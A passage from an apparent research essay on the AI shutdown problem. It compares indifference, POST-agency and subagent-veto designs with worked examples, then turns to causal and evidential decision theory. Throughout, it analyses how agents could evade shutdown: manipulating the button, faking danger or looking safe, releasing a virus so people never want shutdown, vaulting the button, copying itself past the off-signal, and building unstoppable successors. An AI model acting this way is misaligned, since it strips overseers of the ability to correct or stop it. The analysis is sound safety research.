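4. It prefers NN to SN, because NN is worth 0.1 more whoever wins (weak indifference).

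These preferences are circular, so whichever act the agent picks, it prefers another. The same problem arises for any utility function U that gives different values to at least two outcomes, because gambles between those outcomes can reproduce the whole table up to scale. An agent may never face such a choice, but no method of building agents can guarantee both conditions in all situations without producing circular preferences.

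A commenter translated the story into shutdown terms. Northland's victory stands for the agent staying on, and visiting Northland stands for behaving in a way that looks dangerous, so humans will probably shut the agent down. Betting on Northland means building factories and laboratories that are useful only if the agent keeps running. Betting on Southland means doing cautious work that people can interrupt without any real loss.

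An agent that bets accurately therefore chooses between NS and SN. In NS, it does interruptible work and fakes danger to get itself shut down, which shows the incentive to cause a press. In SN, it builds factories and spends effort on looking safe because it has an incentive to prevent a press. An agent that satisfies weak indifference rejects both, but its remaining options are wasteful. It can build factories that it will probably never use, or do interruptible work when it will probably be left running.

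### What each agent gives up

The conditioning agent from the 2015 paper satisfies weak indifference, because it compares acts only by the U_N they yield if the button stays up. It must therefore violate sane pure bets. Suppose U_N counts the paperclips that exist a year from now, and the agent can bet on whether anyone will press its button. The bet goes into a sealed container that nobody opens for 364 days, so it can't affect whether the button is pressed. A researcher then settles the bet by making one paperclip if the button stayed up, or destroying a million if it was pressed.

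The agent accepts the bet however likely a press is. With a press probability of 0.99, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average, but the agent values it at +1 because the correction term makes up for whatever the agent loses after a press.

The proof uses conditional expectations, whereas Taylor's formula uses interventions. For the four acts in the war, the two give the same numbers. Once the agent has chosen an act, the payoff depends only on who wins. Learning that Northland has won tells the agent nothing else about its payoff, so setting Northland's victory by fiat gives the same expected utility. The next table shows how three agents score the acts, with Northland's victory standing for an unpressed button:

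| | NN | NS | SS | SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning agent | **1.0** | −0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Equal weights under do(...) | **0.5** | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| Accurate bettor | 0.1 | **0.8** | 0.1 | **0.8** |

The agent with equal weights ranks SS above NS and NN above SN, so it satisfies weak indifference. But it violates sane pure bets, because it ranks NN above NS although the courier's destination is the same in both and NS is worth eight times as much.

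The accurate bettor, by contrast, prefers NS to SS even though SS pays more whoever wins, because NS sends the courier to talk the other side into surrendering. Once the courier has left with the NS letter, the agent also has a stake in the war, since it is better off by 1 if Southland wins.

A commenter noticed that NS and SN are tied at 0.8, so the agent could toss a fair coin between them. Its expected utility would still be 0.8, each country would win with probability 0.5, and the agent could "claim supreme unbiasedness". But it would be unbiased only on average, since one king would still hear the courier's speech. If one of the two acts were worth slightly more, the agent would have to choose between extra utility and neutrality.

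Taylor and Olah's full rule looks for a plan that is still the best when the agent holds the event's probability fixed. It takes the remaining option, which is to allow circular preferences. If the agent can choose only between NN and NS, the probability of a Northland victory is 0.1 either way, so the agent bets accurately and picks NS. Between NS and SS it picks SS, because SS is better at any fixed probability. In the same way, it picks SN over SS and NN over SN. When all four acts are available, the only stable plan is to toss a fair coin between NN and SS. The rule assigns this plan a value of 0.5, but its actual value is 0.1, and none of the four acts is worth less.

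Audere hopes for a design that breaks one of the conditions only in limited ways, with known bounds on the losses. Fixed weights limit the odds at which an agent will bet. With equal weights, it won't stake more than one paperclip to win one if the button stays up. To accept the million-paperclip bet, it would have to give the unpressed case a weight above 0.999999. But fixed weights don't limit the size of the stake, and an agent that is almost certain to be shut down will still lose nearly every bet of this kind.

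### Weak indifference can make an agent manage the news

The conditional wording of weak indifference can require the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Suppose a coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the agent can choose between two machines. The first presses the button whenever the coin lands tails and four times out of five when it lands heads. The second presses it one time out of five when the coin lands tails and never when it lands heads.

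| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a press | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility, given that the button is up | 10 | 5.6 |
| Expected utility, given that the button is down | 4.4 | 0 |
| Expected utility overall | 5 | 5 |

Neither machine affects the coin. Yet weak indifference requires the agent to prefer the first machine, even if that reduces its utility by 4, because the agent would still do better in both cases (6 against 5.6, and 0.4 against 0). The agent would give up most of its utility to raise the probability of a press from 0.1 to 0.9.

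An agent planning under do(pressed) and do(unpressed) values both machines at 5 and won't pay for either. Designers who use interventions should therefore restate weak indifference in terms of do(...), which removes this fault. The restated condition still conflicts with sane pure bets, because the war produces the same circle.

### A virus that makes people love the AI

The commenter who translated the war in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* into shutdown terms also argued that sane pure bets is the condition to reject. For example, an AI might be assigned to use nanomedicine to make people more intelligent, and score higher the sooner they benefit. It could run careful studies with human cooperation and scale up what works. Or it could release a virus that raises intelligence but also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never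 want to shut it down.

The probability of a press is close to zero in both cases. In the first, people have no reason to press the button, and in the second, the virus has removed their wish to. The virus works sooner because nobody delays its release, so sane pure bets favours it.

The commenter concluded that a solution needs counterfactuals, and proposed a formula like Taylor's, with fixed weights that reflect how worried the designers are at the start. No utility function seemed to represent this formula, so the commenter suspected that the agent would be irrational in some way, and was inclined to want that. But with Taylor's hidden die, an agent with an ordinary utility function behaves in nearly the same way. Such an agent bets badly by the standard of U because it maximizes a different utility function.

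The new formula doesn't clearly rule out the virus, either. Suppose the studies are worth 10 under U_N and the virus 15, and shutdown is worth the same after either. Under do(unpressed), the virus is still worth 5 more, so the agent releases it. The intervention removes the advantage the AI gets from people not pressing the button, but not the advantage of a faster release, and U_N has no penalty for rewriting people's values.

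The objection does show that the sane pure bets condition covers much more than bets. It applies to any two acts that make a press equally likely, however they do so. The proof needs a much narrower condition, because both times it uses this one, the courier makes the same trip with a different letter. Designers could therefore limit the condition to acts that differ only in what the agent wagers. The virus would then fall outside it, but the agent's preferences about the war would still be circular.

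Another commenter didn't want an AI to make contingency plans for its own benefit after a press. Under this commenter's replacement condition, when two acts make a press equally likely, the agent compares them only by how well they do if it stays on. The agent then always bets on Northland, which breaks the circle. But Audere replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press its button.

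Other commenters objected to indifference itself. One thought an agent should want to shut down whenever its users want it to. The reply was that an agent with this wish and a separate motive to stay on has a reason to make its users want it on, which it could do by being helpful or by letting them believe that it is.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

Thornley proposes to give up a different assumption, completeness, which two of his three theorems about shutdown rely on. A complete agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, in which case any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that has ordinary preferences between lives of the same length, measured by when it shuts down, but none between lives of different lengths, even if one of them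 is improved. It can therefore prefer earning $3 to earning $2 before a late shutdown, and have no preference between either of these and an early shutdown. Thornley compares it to a customer who has no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel, and so won't pay a dollar to bias the spin. The agent likewise won't pay to make an early or a late shutdown more likely.

This avoids the theorems that assume completeness, but Audere's proof never uses that assumption. Thornley's principle that the agent won't accept a loss to cause such shifts is weak indifference applied to shutdown times, so the agent must still violate sane pure bets or have circular preferences. His final rule adds up the expected utilities given each possible shutdown time, without weighting them by probability. If the two results of the war stand for two shutdown times, the rule gives the four acts scores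 of 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, which are double those of the agent with equal weights.

The gaps in the agent's preferences matter mainly during training. Thornley expects a competent deployed agent to assign some probability to every shutdown time, whatever it does, and his rule ranks all such options. Designers can also scale the utilities so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely. Its bets will then be accurate only while early shutdown is that unlikely.

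Thornley acknowledges that the rule can also make the agent manage the news, because it conditions on the shutdown time. In his example, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if a coin toss has made it lucrative to stay on. The robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leaves them at $2 given an early one. The agent builds the robot if it costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects such schemes to be costly in practice, and the cheapest ones to be so conspicuous that humans would notice and shut the agent down.

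The agent's indifference can also lose its owner money. In another of Thornley's examples, the agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn a further $100 if it isn't shut down early. The probability of early shutdown is 0.01 if the agent works and 0.99 if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. Thorstad argues that designs made for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and leaves open whether that loss is worth accepting.

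The agent reasons like the tax dodger, who forgot that paying makes jail less likely, but it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a driver refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect her parked car, because she would rather not have paid whether or not her windscreen is smashed. He argues that the cases differ because the driver prefers an intact windscreen, whereas the agent has no preference between a long life and a short one. But the agent's owner, like the driver, does care which outcome occurs, and loses $97 on average when the agent steals.

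## Two subagents that each take the button's state as given

The impossibility proof still allows designs that give up accurate betting. John Wentworth and David Lorell published one in January 2024, in *A shutdown problem proposal*. It splits the agent into two subagents, each certain of what will happen to the button. The working subagent pursues U_N and is certain the button will stay up, while the shutdown subagent pursues U_S and is certain the button will go down. The AI takes only actions that both subagents accept.

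Wentworth and Lorell use essentially the same two-step model as the 2015 paper and take U_N and U_S as given. They want an agent that obeys its button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds only agents of the same kind. As they understand it, this combination of demands is the one MIRI had the most trouble meeting.

### A veto on each side

Each subagent maximizes its own expected utility:

*working subagent: E[U_N | do(unpressed), observations]*

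*shutdown subagent: E[U_S | do(pressed), observations]*

If either subagent vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the subagents are ideal reasoners, that they can sign binding contracts with each other, and that the default is not the best outcome for either.

Everitt commented that this seemed closely related to Taylor's design, which uses the same two expected values. But Taylor's agent adds them, so a large gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. Soares's agent also adds its two goals, which is why it would leave the safe halt out of its machinery if doing so raised U_N enough. A shutdown subagent with a veto compares the machinery only with the default, so a gain in U_N doesn't affect its decision unless the working subagent can offer it something in return.

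Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about how the pair will behave. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. Suppose each subagent values controlling the AI at the second step at 10, leaving control to the other at 0, and a compromise at 5. Instead of compromising, they could agree that the working subagent takes over if the button isn't pressed and the shutdown subagent takes over if it is. Each is certain that the button will be in the state that gives it control, so each values this deal at 10 and accepts it. Once the button's state is known, the AI therefore pursues U_N or U_S alone, as the designers wanted.

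A commenter connected this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, generalized to people who disagree about the facts. The group maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the weights shift over time as if the members were betting their influence over the group's decisions. If each member's weight is multiplied by the probability that member gave to what happened, a press reduces the working subagent's weight to zero, because that subagent gave a press zero probability.

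This also suggests an answer to another commenter, who asked whether the subagents could be 99.99% certain instead of 100%. If they start with equal weights, a press leaves the working subagent with a weight of 0.0001. That is harmless unless U_N has about 10,000 times as much at stake as U_S.

The bet is meant to rule out a subtler kind of manipulation, known as trammelling, which came up in the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose the AI is equally likely to face a rich situation, where it could make 10 paperclips, or a poor one, where it could make 1. The humans would press the button only in the rich situation, so the AI expects to make 0.5 paperclips. If it instead blocks the press in the rich situation and causes one in the poor situation, it expects to make 5, and the overall probability of a press is still 0.5. A commenter asked why this would matter if the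 probability didn't change. The reply was that people want to choose *when* the button is pressed, and this AI overrules them in both situations.

Ordinary subagents with vetoes might agree to such a swap. Wentworth and Lorell's working subagent sees no gain in it, because it already assumes that the button will stay up in both situations and so expects 5.5 paperclips. In the comments, a defender of the design calls the bet on the button a "free move", since each subagent expects only to gain from it. Any further deal has to look good to both subagents after they have made that bet.

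Less capable subagents might think of a worse deal first and bind themselves to it. One commenter suggested giving them a hint in plain English to bet everything on the button. The reply was that limits on reasoning stop mattering once a mind is capable enough. The example given was that even a planet-sized computer could hardly improve on the standard statistical description of a gas, because chaos wipes out all the other information. But contracts between subagents are binding, and the subagents would presumably sign their first ones before the AI became that capable.

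### Keeping the option to shut down

The second claim is that whatever the AI does at the first step must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The AI therefore wouldn't normally build a successor that pursues only U_N, because the shutdown subagent would veto it.

A dispute about Holtman's car factory provides a test. One commenter thought that Holtman had already solved the problem in 2019. The reply predicted that Holtman's agent would build successors that resist shutdown, and proposed a simple case. At the start, the agent chooses between two machines and then has no more decisions to make. One machine makes a petrol car at every step forever. The other does the same until somebody presses the button, then switches to electric cars. As before, a petrol car is worth 2 before a press and −2 after it, while an electric car is worth 1. The table gives the value of each step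 after the button's state is settled:

| | Machine that ignores the button | Machine that obeys it |
|---|---|---|
| Working subagent, under do(unpressed) | 2 | 2 |
| Shutdown subagent, under do(pressed) | −2 | **1** |
| Holtman's agent, after a real press | **2** | 1 |

The working subagent is indifferent to which machine the AI builds, and the shutdown subagent prefers the one that obeys the button. Holtman's agent prefers the one that doesn't obey, because its correction term adds the U_N it could get by carrying on after the press, and a machine that has already switched to electric cars produces less U_N.

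Holtman's defender answered that the basic version of the agent is indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable successors, and that an improved version chose stoppable ones in simulation. The basic agent would be indifferent if the machine switched only when the agent passed on the signal, since an agent that carried on with U_N wouldn't pass it on. If the machine reads the button directly, the numbers support the prediction, at least before Holtman adds a penalty.

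Wentworth and Lorell allow one exception to the second claim. The AI may build a successor that pursues only U_N if this is no worse for U_S. They consider this reasonable, but that depends on what U_S covers. If U_S rewards only the original AI for shutting down, as in the story of the AI whose drones carry on without it, both subagents would approve of a successor with no button.

The veto could also be too strict. A commenter imagined an investment that loses 1 at the first step and gains 10 at every later step, while the default gains nothing. Designers would usually want the AI to invest. But the shutdown subagent is sure that the AI will shut down at the second step, so it expects only the loss. The reply was that the two subagents have different utility functions, and U_S may not count that loss.

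This answers the example, but a useful U_S must count some of the downsides of investing, because a half-built factory is harder to shut down safely than an empty field. If the default is to leave the field empty, the shutdown subagent will veto the factory no matter how small the extra danger or how large the return.

### One subagent for every moment

For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell use one subagent for each step at which the first press might come, and one more for the case in which it never comes:

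*first press at step T: E[U_S | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations]*

*no press ever: E[U_N | do(unpressed at every step), observations]*

Holtman's factory, which runs for 25 steps, would need 26 subagents. If nobody presses the button at step 6, the subagent that was certain of a press at that step loses its bets, and the others continue.

A commenter thought the original pair might agree on a successor that checked the button only in the first round. Nobody is likely to press it that early, when the AI has hardly done anything. The successor would then pursue U_N for good and eventually destroy the button, which would no longer affect its goal. Neither subagent would object, since each is sure that the button will be in the state it takes as given in the first round.

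The answer in the thread was that the two-subagent version is meant to handle only one opportunity for a press. The extended version does better, because the subagent for step 5 expects a press at step 5 and would veto a successor that would ignore it, as long as the default was better for that subagent. But this protection lasts only through the last step that has its own subagent. In the factory, none of the 26 subagents would object to a successor that ignored the button from step 26 onwards.

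Wentworth and Lorell hope to extend the design to richer instructions, with one subagent for every sequence of instructions people might give. A commenter objected that the number of vetoes would grow exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no instructions allow about a million sequences. If each subagent had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of vetoing a plan, the plan would avoid every veto less than once in 30,000 attempts. The commenter still thought the design might plausibly solve the shutdown problem, where the number of subagents grows only with the number of steps.

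Another commenter proposed replacing all these certainties with a single assumption. When the AI calculates utilities, it assumes that the decision to shut it down has a fixed half-life, say ten years, that its actions can't change. It may still predict people's decisions as well as it can for every other purpose.

This AI plans for a 50% chance of shutdown in the next decade, however long people have left it alone, so it always has a reason to keep the button working. This avoids a fault in one version of tailcalled's design, in which the agent grew steadily more confident that nobody would ever try to stop it. But like Hobson's AI, this AI would not treat a hand moving towards the button as a warning.

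### Three scenarios and a lottery

Wentworth and Lorell are least sure of their third claim, that the agent won't manipulate the button. A commenter tried to refute it with a paperclip lottery that somebody else has entered the AI in. If the AI wins, it gets a lot of paperclips and becomes harder to shut down. The commenter argued that both subagents would agree to keep the button up after a win, and supported this with three equally likely scenarios:

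- **A:** the button goes down, and U_N and U_S are both 0.
- **B:** the button stays up, and both are 0.
- **C:** the AI controls the button, U_N is 6 and U_S is −6.

The AI's only decision is what to do with the button in scenario C. The payoffs depend on the scenario and not on this decision, yet with ordinary conditioning both subagents care about it:

| | AI presses in C | AI doesn't press in C |
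|---|---|---|
| U_N, given that the button is up | 0 | **3** |
| U_S, given that the button is down | −3 | **0** |
| U_N under do(unpressed) | 2 | 2 |
| U_S under do(pressed) | −2 | −2 |

If the AI presses the button in C, the working subagent considers only B and expects 0, while the shutdown subagent averages A and C and expects (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If the AI doesn't press it, the working subagent averages B and C and expects 3, while the shutdown subagent considers only A and expects 0. Both expect 3 more if the AI doesn't press, so they agree to leave the button unpressed. This is the same trick as with the coin and the arm, but here it makes two subagents with opposed interests agree.

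Under do(...), each subagent averages all three scenarios whatever the AI decides. The working subagent expects (0 + 0 + 6)/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent expects (0 + 0 − 6)/3 = −2, so neither can gain from the decision. The reply in the thread explained that, from the subagents' point of view, the AI has no control over the button in scenario C. The commenter had assumed ordinary conditioning and accepted this explanation.

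### A button in a vault

The same commenter then raised a problem that the do-operator doesn't solve. Both subagents have bet everything on whether the button is pressed, and their plans treat the press as something humans don't influence. They care a great deal about seeing the result, which people could prevent by cutting a wire or standing between the button and a camera. The subagents would therefore want to keep the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no humans nearby.

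Suppose people near the button cause the AI to misread it 2% of the time, and a correct reading gives each subagent 10 more units of utility than a wrong one. Each subagent expects to lose 0.2 units by letting people near the button, so both will agree to the vault if it reduces each one's utility by less than that. With the button locked in the vault, the AI would read it perfectly, but nobody could press it.

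Elsewhere in the thread, a defender of the design argues that the AI would tamper with the button's signal only to make it more accurate, because each subagent is sure that an accurate reading will favour it. That is right, but the vault is one way to make the signal more accurate.

The subagents maintain only what lies between the intervention and the AI's decisions. If the designers intervene on the button, the subagents will maintain the wire that connects it to the AI. Another commenter considered an intervention on the signal inside the AI instead. The AI could then copy itself to other computers without the parts that receive the signal, because both subagents would believe that the signal would arrive anyway. In reality, the button would have no effect on the copies.

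Neither subagent protects the humans, whose actions come before the button in the causal graph. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI wouldn't particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators. The shutdown subagent wouldn't veto the removal of the button either, as a commenter learned by asking. The hope is that the working subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects to stay unpressed, but like Armstrong's indifferent AI, it might still take the button apart for raw materials.

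The subagents must also agree on what counts as a press. Suppose somebody pushes the button after its wire has broken. If one subagent goes by the button's position and the other by the signal, each will conclude that it should control the AI, and the contract won't settle which of them does. Wentworth and Lorell list this among the problems they don't attempt to solve.

They also set aside the danger that a subagent escapes the arrangement and acts alone. One commenter expected the subagents to try to murder each other before the button press to get rid of the veto. In the two-step version, a subagent that kills the other gains only one step without a veto, because it expects to take full control after that anyway. With many steps, the subagent that expects the button never to be pressed may face vetoes for most of the AI's life, so it has much more to gain.

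### Paying for consent

Doing nothing is the obvious default because it should be fairly harmless, but it may also be what U_S rewards most, in which case the shutdown subagent will veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell say that U_S must somehow make it possible to do better than the default. A commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the problem it was meant to help solve.

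Another commenter suggested keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding a separate action, "do nothing and give the shutdown subagent +1 reward". A useful job would still have to beat the default on its own, but the new action could help if the subagents can sign contracts that include lotteries. Suppose doing nothing is worth 10 to the shutdown subagent and a useful job is worth 9.9, because it carries a small risk. The new action is worth 11. The subagents could agree to take it one time in 11 and do the job the other ten times, which gives the shutdown subagent an average of 10, the same as doing nothing.

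A larger bonus lets the AI do more work, but it also makes the shutdown subagent more willing to accept plans it would otherwise veto. With a bonus of 1,000, it would let the AI carry out a plan worth −500 to it about 66% of the time, provided the AI takes the new action the rest of the time. The veto then guarantees only that U_S does as well as the default *on average*, so the agent could take a dangerous action most of the time, which the designers did not intend.

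Designers would also have to decide how to divide the gains from cooperation. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the working subagent, so that people could watch the AI do its job while keeping the option of shutting it down. A commenter doubted that they could do this while every subagent held a veto. Any of the 26 subagents in the factory could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything until it got one. If others made similar threats, each would have a reason to commit to its threat first.

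The commenter considered three remedies: giving some subagents more computing power, making some vetoes work only part of the time, and adjusting what the subagents expect of one another. All three seemed messy or likely to cause new problems.

Bargaining power also affects how the AI as a whole bets. In the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a defender of the design expects the subagents together to act as some kind of expected-utility maximizer, and expects the probability it assigns to the button being pressed to depend mostly on their bargaining power rather than on the evidence. The division of power would then serve the same role as the weight q in Taylor's design, except that the subagents would settle it by negotiation.

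One commenter asked why the AI needed subagents. A single agent could consider only actions that beat the default on both expected utilities. The designers could then favour ordinary work by having it choose whichever of these actions was best for U_N. This agent would have no subagents that could threaten or murder each other, so it would need no contracts between them. It would still need a good default and would still plan as if the humans had no influence on the button.

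### A third subagent that knows the odds

That last assumption exposes the subagents to the same losing bets as Taylor's agent. Wentworth and Lorell also worry that bets with outsiders who have accurate beliefs could give the AI a reason to manipulate the button.

A bet could give someone else a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose an outsider offers the AI 1 unit of money now in return for everything it owns if the button is pressed. The working subagent accepts because it is sure it will never have to pay. The shutdown subagent is sure the AI will have to pay, but it has no objection if U_S gives no weight to money. The outsider then stands to gain a lot if the button is pressed. Neither subagent minds, because neither believes the outsider can influence the button.

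The first fix suggested in the thread was to add a third subagent. It would use the true model of the world, without interventions, and care only about making money in the AI's internal betting market. It would bet against the other two whenever they offered foolish odds, which should bring the AI's probabilities back in line with the evidence.

If the probability that the humans try to press the button is 0.4 in the stranger's bet, the working subagent puts the chance of a malfunction at 0.4 and the shutdown subagent puts it at 0.6, but the third subagent knows that it is almost 0. In a simple market, the price is the average of these beliefs, weighted by how much money each bettor has. If the first two are equally rich, the third needs about 98% of the money to bring the price down to 0.01. It would have to hold that share without having a similar say in what the AI does.

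The proposed repair came with a warning that the third subagent might give the AI a new reason to influence the button, and with an admission that there was no good argument either way. An example shows what it depends on. Suppose the third subagent is rich enough to keep prices accurate. A ticket that pays 1 if the button stays up then costs 0.6, and a ticket that pays 1 if it goes down costs 0.4. The other two spend all they have on tickets for the outcome they are sure of, and the third sells them:

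| Money of working and shutdown subagents | Tickets sold for "up" | Tickets sold for "down" | Third subagent's profit if up | Third subagent's profit if down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 150 | 25 | −50 | **75** |
| 60 and 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the working subagent has most of the money, matching the bargaining power Wentworth and Lorell would give it. The third subagent is then 125 better off if the button is pressed. It would be indifferent only if the others' money were divided in proportion to the true probabilities, which change whenever the AI's behaviour alarms or reassures people.

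This stake is harmless as long as the third subagent can't act on it. But the other two bet influence over the AI, and if the third wins some, it can use that influence to win its next bet, even if it doesn't otherwise care what the AI does. The designers could reward it with something that can't be exchanged for influence. It would still set the prices that the other two use to plan, and it might gain by misleading them.

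A general argument, already available when Wentworth and Lorell published their design, also implies that the repair would restore some motive to influence the button. The person who suggested the third subagent in a reply knew of no argument that bad bets were *necessary* for an agent to be safely correctable. Eight months earlier, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* had shown a conflict between avoiding bad bets and being safely correctable. If the third subagent corrected all of the AI's bets, the AI would therefore lose its indifference in at least some situations, or end up with circular preferences. The proof doesn't establish how strong the resulting motive would be, and it doesn't rule out a third subagent that corrects only some of the bets.

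## What causal and evidential decision theory say about such bets

Agents built on the shutdown designs lose money because they ignore a correlation that they know about. An ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) agent would refuse the bets that these agents accept, so the fault does not come from CDT, even though philosophers have long made the same complaint about that theory. A CDT agent loses money only on bets that involve somebody who can predict its choice.

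### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already studied the person and put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected them to take only that box. Otherwise, she left it empty. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

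Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the person's choice is evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000, so the person should take one. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the contents are already settled, and taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more whatever they are, so the person should take both.

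This case illustrates Lewis's objection that EDT recommends managing the news. Leaving the $1,000 behind is good news, because it means the person is probably about to become a millionaire, but it doesn't put any money in the box.

The earliest versions of CDT expressed this with counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the person acted in a certain way. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the formula of Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper. The value of an act A is the sum, over all possible outcomes O, of:

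*P(if I were to do A, O would result) × (how much I value O)*

Let m be the person's probability that the million is in the box. If they took one box, their expected payoff would be m × $1,000,000. If they took both, it would be m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for any m. The predictor's record may affect m, but m is the same for both acts.

The formula assumes that there is always a fact about what would result. Gallow's example is a $1 bet on a coin toss that costs $100 to enter. If there is no fact about whether you would win, then "if you took the bet, you would lose $99" and "if you took the bet, you would lose $100" both have probability zero. The formula then gives this terrible bet a value of zero, so an agent following it may take the bet. Lewis avoided the problem by averaging over "dependency hypotheses", each of which gives the chances of the outcomes for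 every available act. The agent weights each hypothesis by its probability, without treating the act as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

People who take one box nearly always leave rich, and defenders of EDT count this in its favour. One influential reply is that the predictor has already fixed how much is on offer, and a CDT agent takes as much of it as possible. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse. Nobody in Newcomb's problem loses money they already had. A stronger objection to CDT needs a case in which a CDT agent chooses to pay and gets nothing in return.

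### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed such a case in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her prediction has a 0.75 probability of being right. Whichever box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so buying it is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average.

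A CDT buyer buys one anyway. At least one box always contains money, so the probabilities he assigns to finding money in each box add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 0.5. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The buyer will also pay to avoid the sale. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday for a sale on Tuesday, and on Monday offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer forecasts his own behaviour on Tuesday as he would any other event, and expects to lose $0.25. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a series of deals that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss.

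Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* gives another example, in which Death predicts whether an agent will stay in town or run, and waits for it in the predicted place. A CDT agent stays or runs with equal probability, and thinks it has an even chance of escaping. As it chooses, it can buy a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives, so it expects to gain 0.5 and buys the ticket. Immediately after it acts, a bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now sees no chance of survival, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent loses 0.5 whatever happens.

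Demski concludes that an agent's causal expectations should equal its conditional ones for any act it might actually perform. A commenter objected that extra bets can change which act is best, so the agent no longer faces the original decision. Demski answered by keeping the bets very small. A more careful version has since replaced the argument.

One possible reply from causal decision theorists is that nobody could predict them well enough, but the seller only has to do slightly better than chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she makes a profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2.50 in the boxes. A buyer might avoid this by tossing a coin, but the seller can leave both boxes empty whenever she expects him to toss one. If the buyer is a computer program that always makes the same choice in the same situation, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly.

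*When to take one box, when to take two*, a paper from August 2026, questions Newcomb's problem in a similar way. It argues for taking both boxes in realistic scenarios, and challenges readers to fully describe a case in which a rational person could come to have the probabilities that the problem requires.

Other replies change the theory. If the buyer follows the plan he would have committed to on Monday, he saves the $0.20, but he still buys a box when the sale is his only decision. If he considers several sets of probabilities and judges each box by the set that is worst for it, he buys nothing, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that, in a closely related case, CDT recommends the risky option only to agents who don't mind risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer think orthodox CDT needs substantial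 changes.

### One's own act and somebody else's

The buyer's mistake resembles that of Taylor's agent. The buyer treats his purchase as independent of the seller's prediction, and the agent treats the state of the button as independent of the humans' attempt. Each bets on a mismatch between two things that almost always, or at least usually, match.

An ordinary CDT agent would refuse the bet that Taylor's agent accepts. When it evaluates do(accept), it cuts only the arrows into its own acceptance. The humans' hands are still connected to the button, so a malfunction remains a one-in-a-million event, and staking 0.9 to win 1 is worth about −0.9. An EDT agent gets the same answer. Taylor's agent values the bet at +0.05 under either theory because the hidden die has changed what it cares about.

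The two agents also respond differently to their losses. The buyer knows on Monday that he will lose money on Tuesday, and he pays to avoid it. Taylor's agent would pay up to 0.05 to make sure the stranger offered the bet. By its own standards it gains from the bet, so warning it would change nothing.

The usual justification for cutting the arrows into an agent's own act is that the agent controls it. Meek and Glymour, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), used this idea to propose that causal and evidential decision theorists can use the same formula, with ordinary conditional probabilities, and that they disagree about what an act is. In a passage quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, they say that a causal decision theorist thinks "an intervention occurs" when someone decides, and an evidential decision theorist denies this.

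A person facing Newcomb's problem will find it hard to believe that they are intervening, because the predictor foresees nearly everybody's choice. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how a defender of CDT can respond, by holding that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other causes in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the person should choose as if their choice were genuine, even if they are confident that it isn't.

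Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises three problems for this approach:

- An intervention may not be available. Suppose a robot's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because she can't see the disposition clearly. Nothing independent of the disposition can then cause the choice, but the robot still has to decide.
- An event can meet the technical definition of an intervention without being anybody's choice. Random electrical fluctuations in a person's muscles would qualify, although the person has no control over them.
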